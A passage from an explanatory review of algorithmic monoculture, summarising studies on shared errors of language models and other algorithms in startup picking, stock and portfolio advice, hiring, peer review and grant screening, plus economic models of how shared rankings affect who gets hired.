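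They ranked the models by F0.5, a score that gives precision twice as much weight as recall, because they reasoned that backing a failure costs an investor more than missing a success. The invented fund suggests that missing a success costs more. There is a case for their choice, though, because a fund with money for 20 companies needs only one or two of the 810 successful founders among its picks. But high precision doesn't help a successful founder whom every fund's model leaves out.

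GPT-4o had the best F0.5 score of the nine models, at 25.1%. By April 2026, three systems built around language models had passed it on the public leaderboard, with scores of 28.1%, 34.0% and 36.6%. The best of them used a model trained with rewards for correct predictions.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with human investors, though they warn against relying on the comparison. Leading venture funds pick successful startups 2.9 times as often as the market average, and GPT-4o's picks succeeded 3.2 times as often as the average founder in VCBench. If GPT-4o kept the same error rates in a market where only 1.9% succeed, about 7.5% of its picks would succeed, compared with 5.6% for the leading funds. However, the funds could choose only from the deals available to them, while GPT-4o could pick any founder in VCBench.

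### Founders too distinctive to include

VCBench has a more serious limitation for studying atypical cases, because it hides some of the details that make founders unusual. The researchers did this to stop models from recognizing founders and remembering what became of them. When they hid only the names, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search identified 77% of a sample of 300 successful founders. They then reduced the figure to 15% by removing employers, places and dates, replacing universities with their international rank, and grouping unusual values together.

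With the less anonymous profiles, o3 found 20.6% of the successful founders instead of 7.0%, and the researchers suspect that most of the difference came from the model recognizing the founders. An investor who tests a model on well-known startups from the past will probably overestimate its ability.

But the same precaution removes much of what makes a founder unusual. The researchers also dropped founders whom models had identified at least twice. If a ship's cook had founded a billion-dollar shipping company, any model with a search engine could have named her, so she would have been among the first dropped. Most of the remaining founders are probably more ordinary than those an investor would most regret missing.

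### Overlooked or unpredictable?

In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) examined how much the VCBench profiles can reveal. He turned each career into 28 features, such as the size of previous employers and whether the founder's degree was relevant to the new company, and trained a conventional prediction program on them. Among the 4,500 founders that VCBench keeps private for testing, the program picked 73 of the 405 who succeeded. It also picked 151 who failed.

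The best clue to success was an earlier "exit", meaning the founder had already sold a company or listed one on the stock market. Among founders with no earlier exit, 8.5% succeeded, compared with 22.8% of those with one and 60% of those with two. But 84% of successful founders had no earlier exit, so this clue would miss most of them. The 84% figure comes from a group with only 81 successes, and Ihlamur's figures for a larger group imply about 92%.

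Those 332 founders were overlooked only if something in their profiles set them apart, as the forecasting system did for the ship's cook. Ihlamur thinks nothing did, because several kinds of program reached about the same limit in more than 120 experiments. He also had Claude Haiku extract further clues, such as depth of expertise, from the written version of each profile. They did not improve predictions, which is unsurprising because VCBench generated the text from the same data. He concludes that better predictions would need information the profiles lack, such as the quality of the idea, the timing and the rest of the team.

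Ihlamur is probably right about most of the 332, but not necessarily all. His program scored 28.1% on the private founders, while the best system on the leaderboard scored 36.6%, so the profiles contained useful information that his program missed. It also learned only from patterns that recur across many founders. With 405 successes in the public data, it could not reliably learn even how two features work together, let alone what an achievement found in only one career means. Founders who look the same on 28 features might look quite different to someone who knows their industry.

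Experienced investors could settle part of this question by reading the same profiles. If they picked some of the missed founders without also picking many who failed, those founders would count as overlooked. Otherwise, their success was unpredictable, like the jockey's.

The program's picks do resemble the French investors' mistake in one way. Among the founders the program picked, those who failed had more prestigious degrees, on average, than those who succeeded. Ihlamur concluded that investors can learn very little from prestige alone.

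### Three models that say "buy"

Language models also advise people who trade shares in large companies. An atypical case here might be a popular stock that is about to fall. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. Zhang counted a Buy as correct if the price rose over roughly the next month, and a Sell as correct if it fell.

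On 189 occasions, all three models gave a Buy or a Sell for the same stock on the same day. All three recommendations were Buys in 97.0% of the cases where the market had been calm or rising, and in 95.6% of the cases where it had fallen. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.03 independent advisers (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96)).

If the three models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time (3p² − 2p³, where p is their average accuracy of 60.1%). It was actually right 59.9% of the time, so asking three models was no better than asking one.

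As with Spiro's forecasts, the shared outcome inflates the correlation of 0.96. Three people who said Buy every day without reading anything would have an error correlation of 1.

The 189 occasions also leave out most of the disagreement. Zhang did not count a Hold as a call, so a day when two models gave a Buy and the third gave a Hold is not among the 189. Claude made 1,109 calls, and on more than 80% of them at least one other model made no call. DeepSeek gave 205 Sells, 27.5% of its calls, compared with 1.8% for Claude, but most of DeepSeek's Sells came when another model made no call. An investor who saw all the advice, including the Holds, would have found considerably less agreement among the three models.

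Even so, Claude and Gemini seem strongly inclined to say Buy. In calm markets, Claude was right on 48.1% of all its calls and Gemini on 49.7%, although 53.2% of the stocks rose. Nvidia's shares fell 47% from October 7 to November 20, but Claude's advice remained almost entirely Buys. Only DeepSeek shifted substantially toward Sells during the year.

None of this shows that the models ignored a warning. Falls in share prices are hard to predict, and Zhang did not test whether the information the models received pointed to a fall. The sample also contains fewer independent cases than its length suggests, because the same few technology stocks recur and tend to move together.

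The models may have learned some of their optimism from people. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) collected 8,868 professional analysts' reports on companies, of which 72% were positive and only 26 reports were negative. Models read each report and then gave their own rating of the company. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when the analyst's rating was removed from the report, and 94.6% of the time when it was left in. Models also often moved toward a false rating that the researchers had substituted to contradict the report.

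Analysts rarely publish negative reports, and a model that reads an optimistic report has some reason to give an optimistic rating. Models from different companies that read the same reports could therefore easily miss the same failing company. Models that saw the analysts' ratings were right about 33% of the time, about as often as the analysts. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time, because Hu and Zhao classed 40% of the stocks as neutral based on their later returns.

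### Similar portfolios for different clients

Advice can also fail an unusual investor. A financial adviser should consider a client's age, income, need for cash, investment period and willingness to take risk. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, to build a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products. To measure how much each client detail mattered, they then trained simple statistical models to predict the portfolios from those details.

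In most of the models, the clients' own statements about risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. These models gave shares to bold clients and bonds to cautious ones, and income had little effect. The other details had more influence on GPT-5.4's choices.

Letting the models search the web made their advice to different clients more alike. Ross and Lo measured the overlap between two clients' portfolios by adding up the smaller of the two percentages held in each product and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the overlap is 0.67 (0.8 / 1.2). For GPT-5.4, the average overlap rose from 0.36 without search to 0.43 with it. It also rose for the two smaller GPT-5.4 models but barely changed for GPT-4o. Search also benefited clients by making their portfolios more diversified.

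Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for each client, and attitude to risk may well deserve the most weight. But they varied each detail almost independently of the others, so their 1,000 clients included many odd combinations, such as older people who wanted high risk or young people with large savings. A single rule is most likely to go wrong for these clients.

An average weight can't show whether a model would respond to one decisive fact. A direct test would describe a client who says she is happy with high risk but needs all the money in three months to buy a house. If the model still put most of it into shares, it would have a blind spot that could leave her unable to buy the house. Ross and Lo tested models from only one company, so their results can't show whether other companies' models would give her better advice.

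## Do people who take AI advice end up making the same choices?

A model's mistake harms an applicant only if someone acts on it. Errors that models share make people's decisions more alike only if people consult the models and shift toward their answers in the same direction. Any later check, such as a second reader, must also fail to correct the mistake.

The more often people accept AI advice, the more often they all make the same choice. Suppose ten recruiters read the ship's cook's application, and each has a 50% chance of missing the line about her forecasting system and rejecting her. If they read it independently, all ten reject her about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). Now suppose each recruiter first sees AI advice to reject her, simply accepts it 60% of the time, and otherwise reads as before. Each then rejects her 80% of the time, and all ten reject her about 11% of the time. If each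 accepts the advice 90% of the time, all ten reject her about 60% of the time.

### Forecasters after ChatGPT

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that three models' forecasting errors were correlated. Spiro also tested whether people had picked up those errors and found no clear sign that they had.

Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after February 1, 2023. The crowd tended to move toward the models' forecasts, but only slightly (a correlation of 0.20). People and models could have moved closer simply because both were getting closer to the truth. After he allowed for how each question turned out, the crowd had moved only about 2% of the way toward the models' forecasts, which could easily be chance.

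The study could not rule out a modest effect. The plausible range runs from a shift of 3% of the way away from the models to 7% of the way toward them, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than those of any of the three models. Because the site combines forecasts by taking a median, a few people copying a model would barely change the result.

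A bigger problem is that none of the three models existed in early 2023, so forecasters could not have consulted them. The forecasters could only have picked up similar errors from the original ChatGPT, which was then about two months old.

Spiro also found that the correlation between people's and models' errors across five subject areas fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's release to −0.28 afterward. On technology questions, people went from overestimating the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points to underestimating it by 8. Spiro suggests that forecasters who knew the technology well may have corrected for AI's overconfidence. However, there were only eight technology questions in the later period and 60 questions overall, and he found that chance could easily produce a change this large.

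### Recruiters who see a recommendation

Hiring experiments can test directly whether people follow AI advice, since researchers control what advice people see. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to pick three of five applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified.

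The researchers simulated the AI recommendations but based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models ranked résumés. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI advice | Recommendations favoring white applicants | Participants who picked more white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white applicants | 74% | 75% |
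| Severe bias toward white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward the other group | 0% | 9% |

Severely biased advice would make people's choices much more alike. If two people each follow the same advice 90% of the time, they favor the same group 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with about 50% without advice.

Doubting the advice did not fully protect people from its influence. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were much less likely to pick white applicants for high-status jobs when the advice favored the other group. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how readily people link race with status. Taking the test first seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

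Because the four main applicants were equally qualified, participants could follow the advice without passing over anyone better. The experiment therefore shows that advice can sway a close decision, but not that people would follow it when it conflicts with strong evidence like the cook's. The test of racial associations would probably not help a recruiter notice the cook's forecasting system.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that professionals followed advice much less closely. In their experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants were real people who had already done a paid task, and each professional's pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The AI was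 a random forest, not a language model. One version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version did not.

Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair and discriminatory versions of the AI equally often. Most would have earned more by always following either version.

If each person picks the recommended candidate 55% of the time, two people with the same advice would make the same choice 50.5% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Yet the professionals slightly favored women without AI and favored men when advised by the discriminatory version. Advice with little influence on each decision can therefore disadvantage a group without making individual decisions much more alike.

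The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to know what caused the gap between 90% and 55%. For example, Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants that the discriminatory version could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each detail had affected the grade. The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them this guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test whether either would help.

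### Better stories that are more alike

People can also become more alike when they use AI to produce ideas rather than to judge them. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one starting idea from GPT-4, some up to five, and the rest worked alone. Of those who could request ideas, 88% did.

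Readers who did not know which writers had used AI scored the stories for novelty and usefulness, which included how publishable they were. Stories by writers offered five AI ideas scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. The least creative writers gained most. But stories by writers with access to AI were also modestly more similar to one another, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among stories written without AI.

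The AI improved each writer's story, so each writer had a good reason to use it. The loss of variety appears only when someone compares many stories.

Later research mostly points the same way. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. AI help raised the creativity of people's work by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the variety of their ideas by 0.86, though the second figure comes from only six comparisons. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human-written essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's. Those studies compared people with a model, not people with and without AI help.

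How much variety is lost depends on the task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports an extreme case in which people designed toys. Only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. These percentages depend on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variety fell as more people adopted the same AI agent, and that giving people more detailed control over the work and using more varied agents helped preserve it. None of these experiments had people choose between candidates, so they show that AI can narrow the ideas people come up with, but not that it narrows whom they select.

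### Peer review

Scientific journals and conferences ask several experts to review each paper, partly because different reviewers notice different things. Many of these reviewers now use AI. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference. A detection tool had labeled 21% of them as fully AI-generated. At another conference, ICML 2026, the organizers found that about 1% of reviews broke a ban on AI that the reviewers had explicitly accepted.

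AI reviewers agree with one another more than human reviewers do. *Stop Automating Peer Review* reports a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Human reviewers also often disagree with one another, so the low correlation between AI and human scores does not mean the AI scores are wrong.

The content of the reviews is better evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. When two different AI models reviewed the same paper, 20.9% of the pairs of criticisms made the same point, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Part of the gap may be because editors deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise. Even so, an editor who replaced three people with three models would probably receive fewer distinct objections. Giving the models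 different instructions might help, since *ReviewerToo* (2025) found that AI reviewers told to be permissive or critical often disagreed with the others.

In some tests, models match human reviewers' scores at least as well as other humans do. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared each reviewer's score with the average of the other human scores for 504 ICLR papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to that average than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were further away. *PRAIB* (2026), which used a different measure, found that GPT-5 agreed with human panels about as well as people did. But *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2's overall ratings differed from human ratings 31% more than human ratings differed from one another. The excess was equally large for ratings of a paper's contribution, but there was none for presentation.

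Judging reviewers by how close they are to an average can also favor those who give middling scores. Suppose three people give a paper 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. Each person's score is, on average, 3 points from the mean of the other two. A model that gives every paper a 5 without reading it would be, on average, only 1 point from those same means. Claude gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones 71% of the time, so it was not giving every paper the same score. But models tend to avoid extreme scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR papers and found that all three used a narrower part of the scale than people did. Human reviewers rated papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters, but none of the models did.

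A narrow range of scores could disadvantage exceptional papers, but exceptional papers are not necessarily unconventional. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) comes a little closer to testing unconventional work. Two people and two models rated 280 papers for a literature review. Of the 31 papers that both people gave top marks, Claude gave top marks to only six. The researchers see this as an indirect sign of a "mainstreaming tendency", in which the model rates papers that represent a field above those that contribute most to it. Claude may instead have applied different criteria for relevance, and the study did not measure how unconventional each paper was.

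AI reviewers could also make papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers, guided by an earlier AI review, without adding new science. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the papers became 6.5% more similar. If authors learn that such rewriting raises scores, unusual papers may look more ordinary before anyone reviews them.

### Funding contests and admissions

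The nearest evidence on grants comes from MIT Solve, which runs contests for social-purpose projects and offers up to $1 million in funding. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run during the first round of its 2024 health equity contest. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 entries should advance. They made some decisions with a recommendation from GPT-4, some with a recommendation and written reasons, and some with no AI help.

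Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry, so the advice moved people in the same direction. Adding written reasons to the advice made no clear difference on factual criteria, but on criteria that required personal judgment, screeners followed the advice 12 points more often when it came with reasons. Experts were just as susceptible as non-experts.

That is a concern for atypical cases, which often depend on judgment. A fluent explanation of why a ship's cook lacks relevant experience could persuade several readers, including experts, to reject her. Screeners did some checking, and those who looked more closely at advice to reject an entry on factual grounds overruled it more often. The experiment did not establish which entries deserved to win, so the extra rejections may have been correct.

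University admissions officers make judgments like those of contest screeners when they read essays and references, so a model's written reasons might influence them too. But results from contest screeners are only indirect evidence about admissions officers, who may have different training and time limits and may discuss difficult cases together.

### What happens in everyday use

Recruiters often ignore AI advice. Kaya and Bogers (*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an older kind of recommendation program, not a conversational language model, listed 100 candidates. The recruiters skipped the list for 21,695 vacancies (37%) and searched the database themselves.

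When the recruiters did use the list, they partly corrected its bias. If they had contacted the candidates at the top, they would have contacted women at 70% of the rate for men. The figure was 79% for the candidates they chose from the list and 88% in their later searches for more people. For the vacancies where they ignored the list, it was 81%.

Seeing the list may have encouraged recruiters to look for people it had left out. But recruiters chose when to use it, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others from the start. The figures also compare all available men and women, not equally qualified ones. Kaya and Bogers did not test whether recruiters who used the list contacted more of the same people.

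In peer review, AI advice has changed what people write and may have changed which papers conferences accept. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR that offered AI feedback on 20,000 reviews, after which 27% of reviewers revised theirs. It also cites a study that compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same papers. The AI-assisted reviews gave slightly higher scores and raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%. Neither study shows whether unusual papers gained or lost.

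Scientists' choice of topics also shows signs of narrowing. *AI and jobs* reports that scientists who use AI publish 67% more papers, but that AI-assisted research covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. These findings include older kinds of AI. The narrowing also need not come from people following a model's suggestions, since scientists may use AI mainly on topics with plenty of data.

AI can also improve decisions by giving people new evidence. *Better Together* (2025) describes two hiring experiments in which employers chose finalists using either résumés or information from AI interviews. The finalists chosen using the interview information passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often. An AI interview might reveal what a résumé screen missed about the ship's cook, if it covered her forecasting system.

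## Who loses when everyone relies on the same judgment?

If every employer relied on the same judgment, and it missed the line about the forecasting system, the ship's cook would never become an analyst. But somebody would still fill each vacancy, so another applicant would gain what she lost. Philosophers and economists have tried to work out who loses overall, mostly with mathematical models. These models treat all shared rankings alike, whether they come from a language model or an older program.

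### The exclusion objection

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but they argue that it doesn't wrong the people it excludes. An employer who picks workers badly fails to serve its own interests, and it has no duty to applicants to serve those interests well.

The case changes if every employer uses the same rule. Work matters so much to people's lives that shutting someone out of it everywhere needs a justification, and a silly rule has none. Creel and Hellman think that even a rule that picks good workers may not be justified, because its only merit is that it serves the employers.

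They give an example with 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One program accepts all the qualified applicants except Juan, and another accepts all except Alice. Each classifies 999 people correctly, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. But if every employer buys the first program, Juan gets no interview anywhere. He may not belong to a disadvantaged group, so an audit that compares groups could easily miss his exclusion.

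In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure of how much different systems fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently.

They then trained simple classifiers on loan and census records. Classifiers trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than classifiers trained on separate samples, although their accuracy was almost identical. Building classifiers on a shared pretrained model had no consistent effect. With images, it led to fewer shared failures than training each classifier from scratch. None of these tests measured results for atypical people separately.

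### The same number of jobs

Bommasani and colleagues accept that some people must be rejected everywhere if there are more candidates than jobs. Hedden and Raghavan base their reply to the exclusion objection on this point. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, monoculture can change who is left without a job, but not how many.

They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Firm 1 chooses first. Suppose we know nothing about the rankings, so every order is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C comes last in two of the six possible orders, so C's chance of being jobless is one in three.

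If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is jobless if Firm 1 ranks A or B first (a chance of 2/3) and Firm 2 then ranks C below the remaining candidate (a chance of 1/2). This happens in 12 of the 36 pairs, so C's chance of being jobless is again one in three.

Hedden and Raghavan use similar reasoning about groups. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. Polyculture can shut out a whole group even when not all 90 rankings put its members in the bottom ten. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second ends up jobless if each firm has a different favorite and hires that person.

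They also doubt that monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is jobless again. If the firms share a ranking, a change in who is ranked last always changes who is jobless.

The one-in-three result depends on knowing nothing about the rankings, but we might know more about the cook's. Suppose she is the best applicant, but any given program will probably miss her key line and rank her last. She will probably be jobless if the firms share one program, but she will probably find work if they use many programs with independent errors, because only one of them has to pick up the line.

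The same number of people find work either way, but a weaker applicant usually gets the cook's job under the shared program. Hedden and Raghavan's reply therefore answers the claim that monoculture leaves more people jobless, but not the complaint that it leaves out the wrong people, which they treat as a separate question about accuracy.

### When places are not fixed

The reply is weaker where the number of places can vary. If every firm hired everyone who scored above a set mark, more people would be hired under polyculture because each applicant would have more chances to pass. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this assumes there are more jobs under polyculture. That is a fair answer for hiring, but early screening often does use a set mark. The repeated rejections that Bommasani and colleagues measured at pymetrics came from this kind of screening, so they show how often people failed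 to reach a human reader, not how many ended up jobless.

In later work, Creel argues that an applicant has a chance at a job only if a person will consider the application. Hedden and Raghavan disagree, because a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They concede that getting through screening can give people confidence or interview practice, and that human consideration might be good in itself. But they expect little benefit from reaching a human reader unless it changes who gets the job.

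A human reader might well help atypical applicants. A recruiter who reads the cook's whole application may notice the line that the software missed. A human reader helps an applicant less when the software has already counted that applicant's strengths.

Some good things are not scarce. Hedden and Raghavan mention film awards, since every jury could choose the same actor. If juries shared a ranking, more actors would go without a prize, although competition might limit this, because viewers would stop watching award shows that all had the same winner.

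Medical diagnosis is a more serious case, left to future research. Patients don't compete for a limited number of correct diagnoses, so if every doctor consults models that miss the same unusual disease, patients who have it are harmed and nobody benefits.

### A better algorithm and worse hires

Employers can also lose from monoculture. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but the evaluators' mistakes are independent. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

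In this invented example, two firms choose among three candidates, only the best of whom would do the job well. An evaluator ranks her first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 61%. The table shows how often a firm hires her, depending on what both firms use.

| What the firm uses | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| The shared algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

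(The figures come from the Mallows model, a standard formula for ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.45 for the algorithm.)

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then hires the good candidate 43.9% of the time, compared with 44.2% if both had kept their evaluators. Both firms miss her when the shared ranking puts her last, but with separate evaluators, one may still find her when the other puts her last.

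Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap can arise whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent rankings put different people at the top, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice. A firm that chooses second then gains from a fresh ranking. Similarly, a committee that has just hired its favorite might do better to rank the remaining candidates again the next day than to hire the runner-up. The second condition is that a firm does better when its rival chooses less accurately, because the rival then leaves more good candidates behind.

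The losses in their examples are small. In one example with two firms, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, the firms gain by sharing it. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing makes no difference or helps.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the damage in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan explain that the best possible outcome is worth at most twice what firms achieve when each pursues its own interest. Up to half the possible value could therefore still be lost, though they expect the loss to be much smaller in all but unusual cases.

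### One good score is enough

Independent judgments can help much more when there are many employers. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a large market with more applicants than jobs. Every firm wants the applicants with the highest true value v, but sees only v plus an error. Under monoculture, every firm makes the same error X about a given applicant, while under polyculture, each of the m firms makes its own independent error.

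The market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. Peng and Garg show that every firm then makes offers to everyone above the same cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. An applicant finds a job if

- v + X > P under monoculture
- v + max(X₁, …, X_m) > P′ under polyculture

The polyculture cutoff, P′, must be higher than P to keep the number of people hired the same, because applicants have more chances to get a high score.

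Under polyculture, then, an applicant's best score decides whether she gets a job, and best scores can rank applicants surprisingly accurately. Suppose two applicants have true values of 0.7 and 0.6, and each error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A single score for each puts them in the wrong order about 40% of the time. With 25 independent scores each, nearly everyone gets at least one that is close to 0.5 too high. This raises both applicants' best scores by about the same amount, so those scores put them in the wrong order only about 3% of the time.

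Peng and Garg prove that when firms judge applicants independently, the chance of being hired approaches 100% for the best applicants and zero for the rest as the number of firms grows. Under monoculture, where every firm uses the same algorithm, adding firms doesn't improve accuracy. With enough firms, independent judgments lead to better hires overall even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than any one firm's judgment.

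### Errors with heavy tails

This result holds only if very large errors are extremely rare. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge overestimates are more common, everyone's chance of a job becomes equal, regardless of merit, as the number of firms grows.

Suppose each firm independently has a 1% chance of wildly overrating any applicant. With ten firms, about 10% of applicants get at least one such score. With 200 firms, 87% do, and merit hardly matters. Peng and Garg compare this to judging students by their best test result instead of their average. Using the best result works if nobody can score far above their ability, but not if flukes are common.

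When employers judge independently, an atypical applicant is more likely to get at least one offer, whether or not the applicant is qualified. If each of ten employers has an independent 20% chance of noticing the cook's forecasting system, she has an 89% chance of at least one offer. The stage magician has the same chance if each employer is independently 20% likely to be fooled by his purchased award. Whether independent judgment leads to better decisions about atypical applicants therefore depends on whether employers more often miss real evidence or believe bad evidence.

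Another assumption of the model is that all firms want the same qualities. Peng and Garg suggest that monoculture would do more harm where firms' needs differ, because a shared score gives less weight to strengths that matter to only one firm. The cook's experience with a fleet is probably worth more to a shipping company than to a bank.

### Applicants who gain from a shared score

Successful applicants can benefit from monoculture. In Peng and Garg's model, an applicant whose shared score is high enough for one offer gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Under polyculture, many people have to accept a firm they like less. Hedden and Raghavan add that applicants with several offers might be able to negotiate higher pay.

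Some strong applicants are almost certain to find a job under polyculture, but perhaps not the one they want. Monoculture improves their chance of getting their first choice but lowers their chance of getting any job. Someone with savings might prefer monoculture, while someone who urgently needs work might not.

Monoculture also removes the advantage of applying widely, because each additional application gets the same score. Polyculture rewards people who can afford to send more applications. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common Application, a form accepted by many US colleges, showing that students who sent at least 15 applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

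### Combining the judgments

Hedden and Raghavan question whether polyculture would produce independent errors, since both people and algorithms tend to share biases. They also point out that a monoculture can use the information in many judgments by combining them into one "ensemble" score.

They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Each firm's estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ensemble averaged all the firms' estimates. Firms that shared the ensemble hired the best people on average. Polyculture did almost as well, and an ordinary shared ranking did worse than both. The pattern was the same whether firms hired in turn or all at once.

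Averaging works well here because errors in the simulation are moderate and equally likely to be too high or too low. It could work badly for the cook. Suppose nine judges miss her key line and give her 3 out of 10, while the tenth notices it and gives her 9. Her average is 3.6, so firms that require a 7 all reject her. Under polyculture, the tenth firm would hire her. An ensemble could use the highest score instead, but that would also help the magician.

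Cost is another obstacle. If one firm uses a personality test and another looks at social media, an ensemble would have to do both. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that collecting every hiring manager's opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

### Giving up after bad luck

These models cover a single round of hiring. Over many rounds, employers learn from how their past hires turned out. Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture may be that it discourages people from trying unfamiliar options. This matters especially for atypical candidates, because employers have seen few people like them.

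They study the problem with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model named after slot machines. Each arm pays out at an unknown rate, and a player learns about an arm only by pulling it. Players can exploit what they know by pulling the arm with the best record so far, or explore by trying an arm they know less about. A greedy player always exploits.

Greedy players can abandon a good arm after early bad luck. Suppose employers know from long experience that 50% of ordinary applicants succeed as analysts. Former ship's cooks would succeed 70% of the time, but employers have hired only one, who did well. They keep hiring cooks as long as at least half of those hired so far have succeeded. If the next two fail, the cooks' record falls to one in three, and the employers stop. The chance that the cooks' record ever drops below half is (0.3/0.7)², or about 18%.

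Once employers stop hiring cooks from a group they wrongly think is weak, they can't correct the mistake, because they no longer see how those cooks perform. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If a weak group gets lucky early on, employers keep hiring from it and soon learn that it is weak.

Under monoculture, all employers learn from the same record, so there is an 18% chance that they all give up on cooks. If the employers instead form five groups that start with the same record but then learn only from their own hires, the chance that all five give up is about 0.02% (0.18^5).

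Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this for two arms. A monoculture's long-run chance of failing to identify the better arm is W, the chance that greedy players settle on the worse arm for good. For k separate groups that start with the same information, that chance is at most W^k. In simulations with 1,000 rounds, failures also became less common as the number of groups rose.

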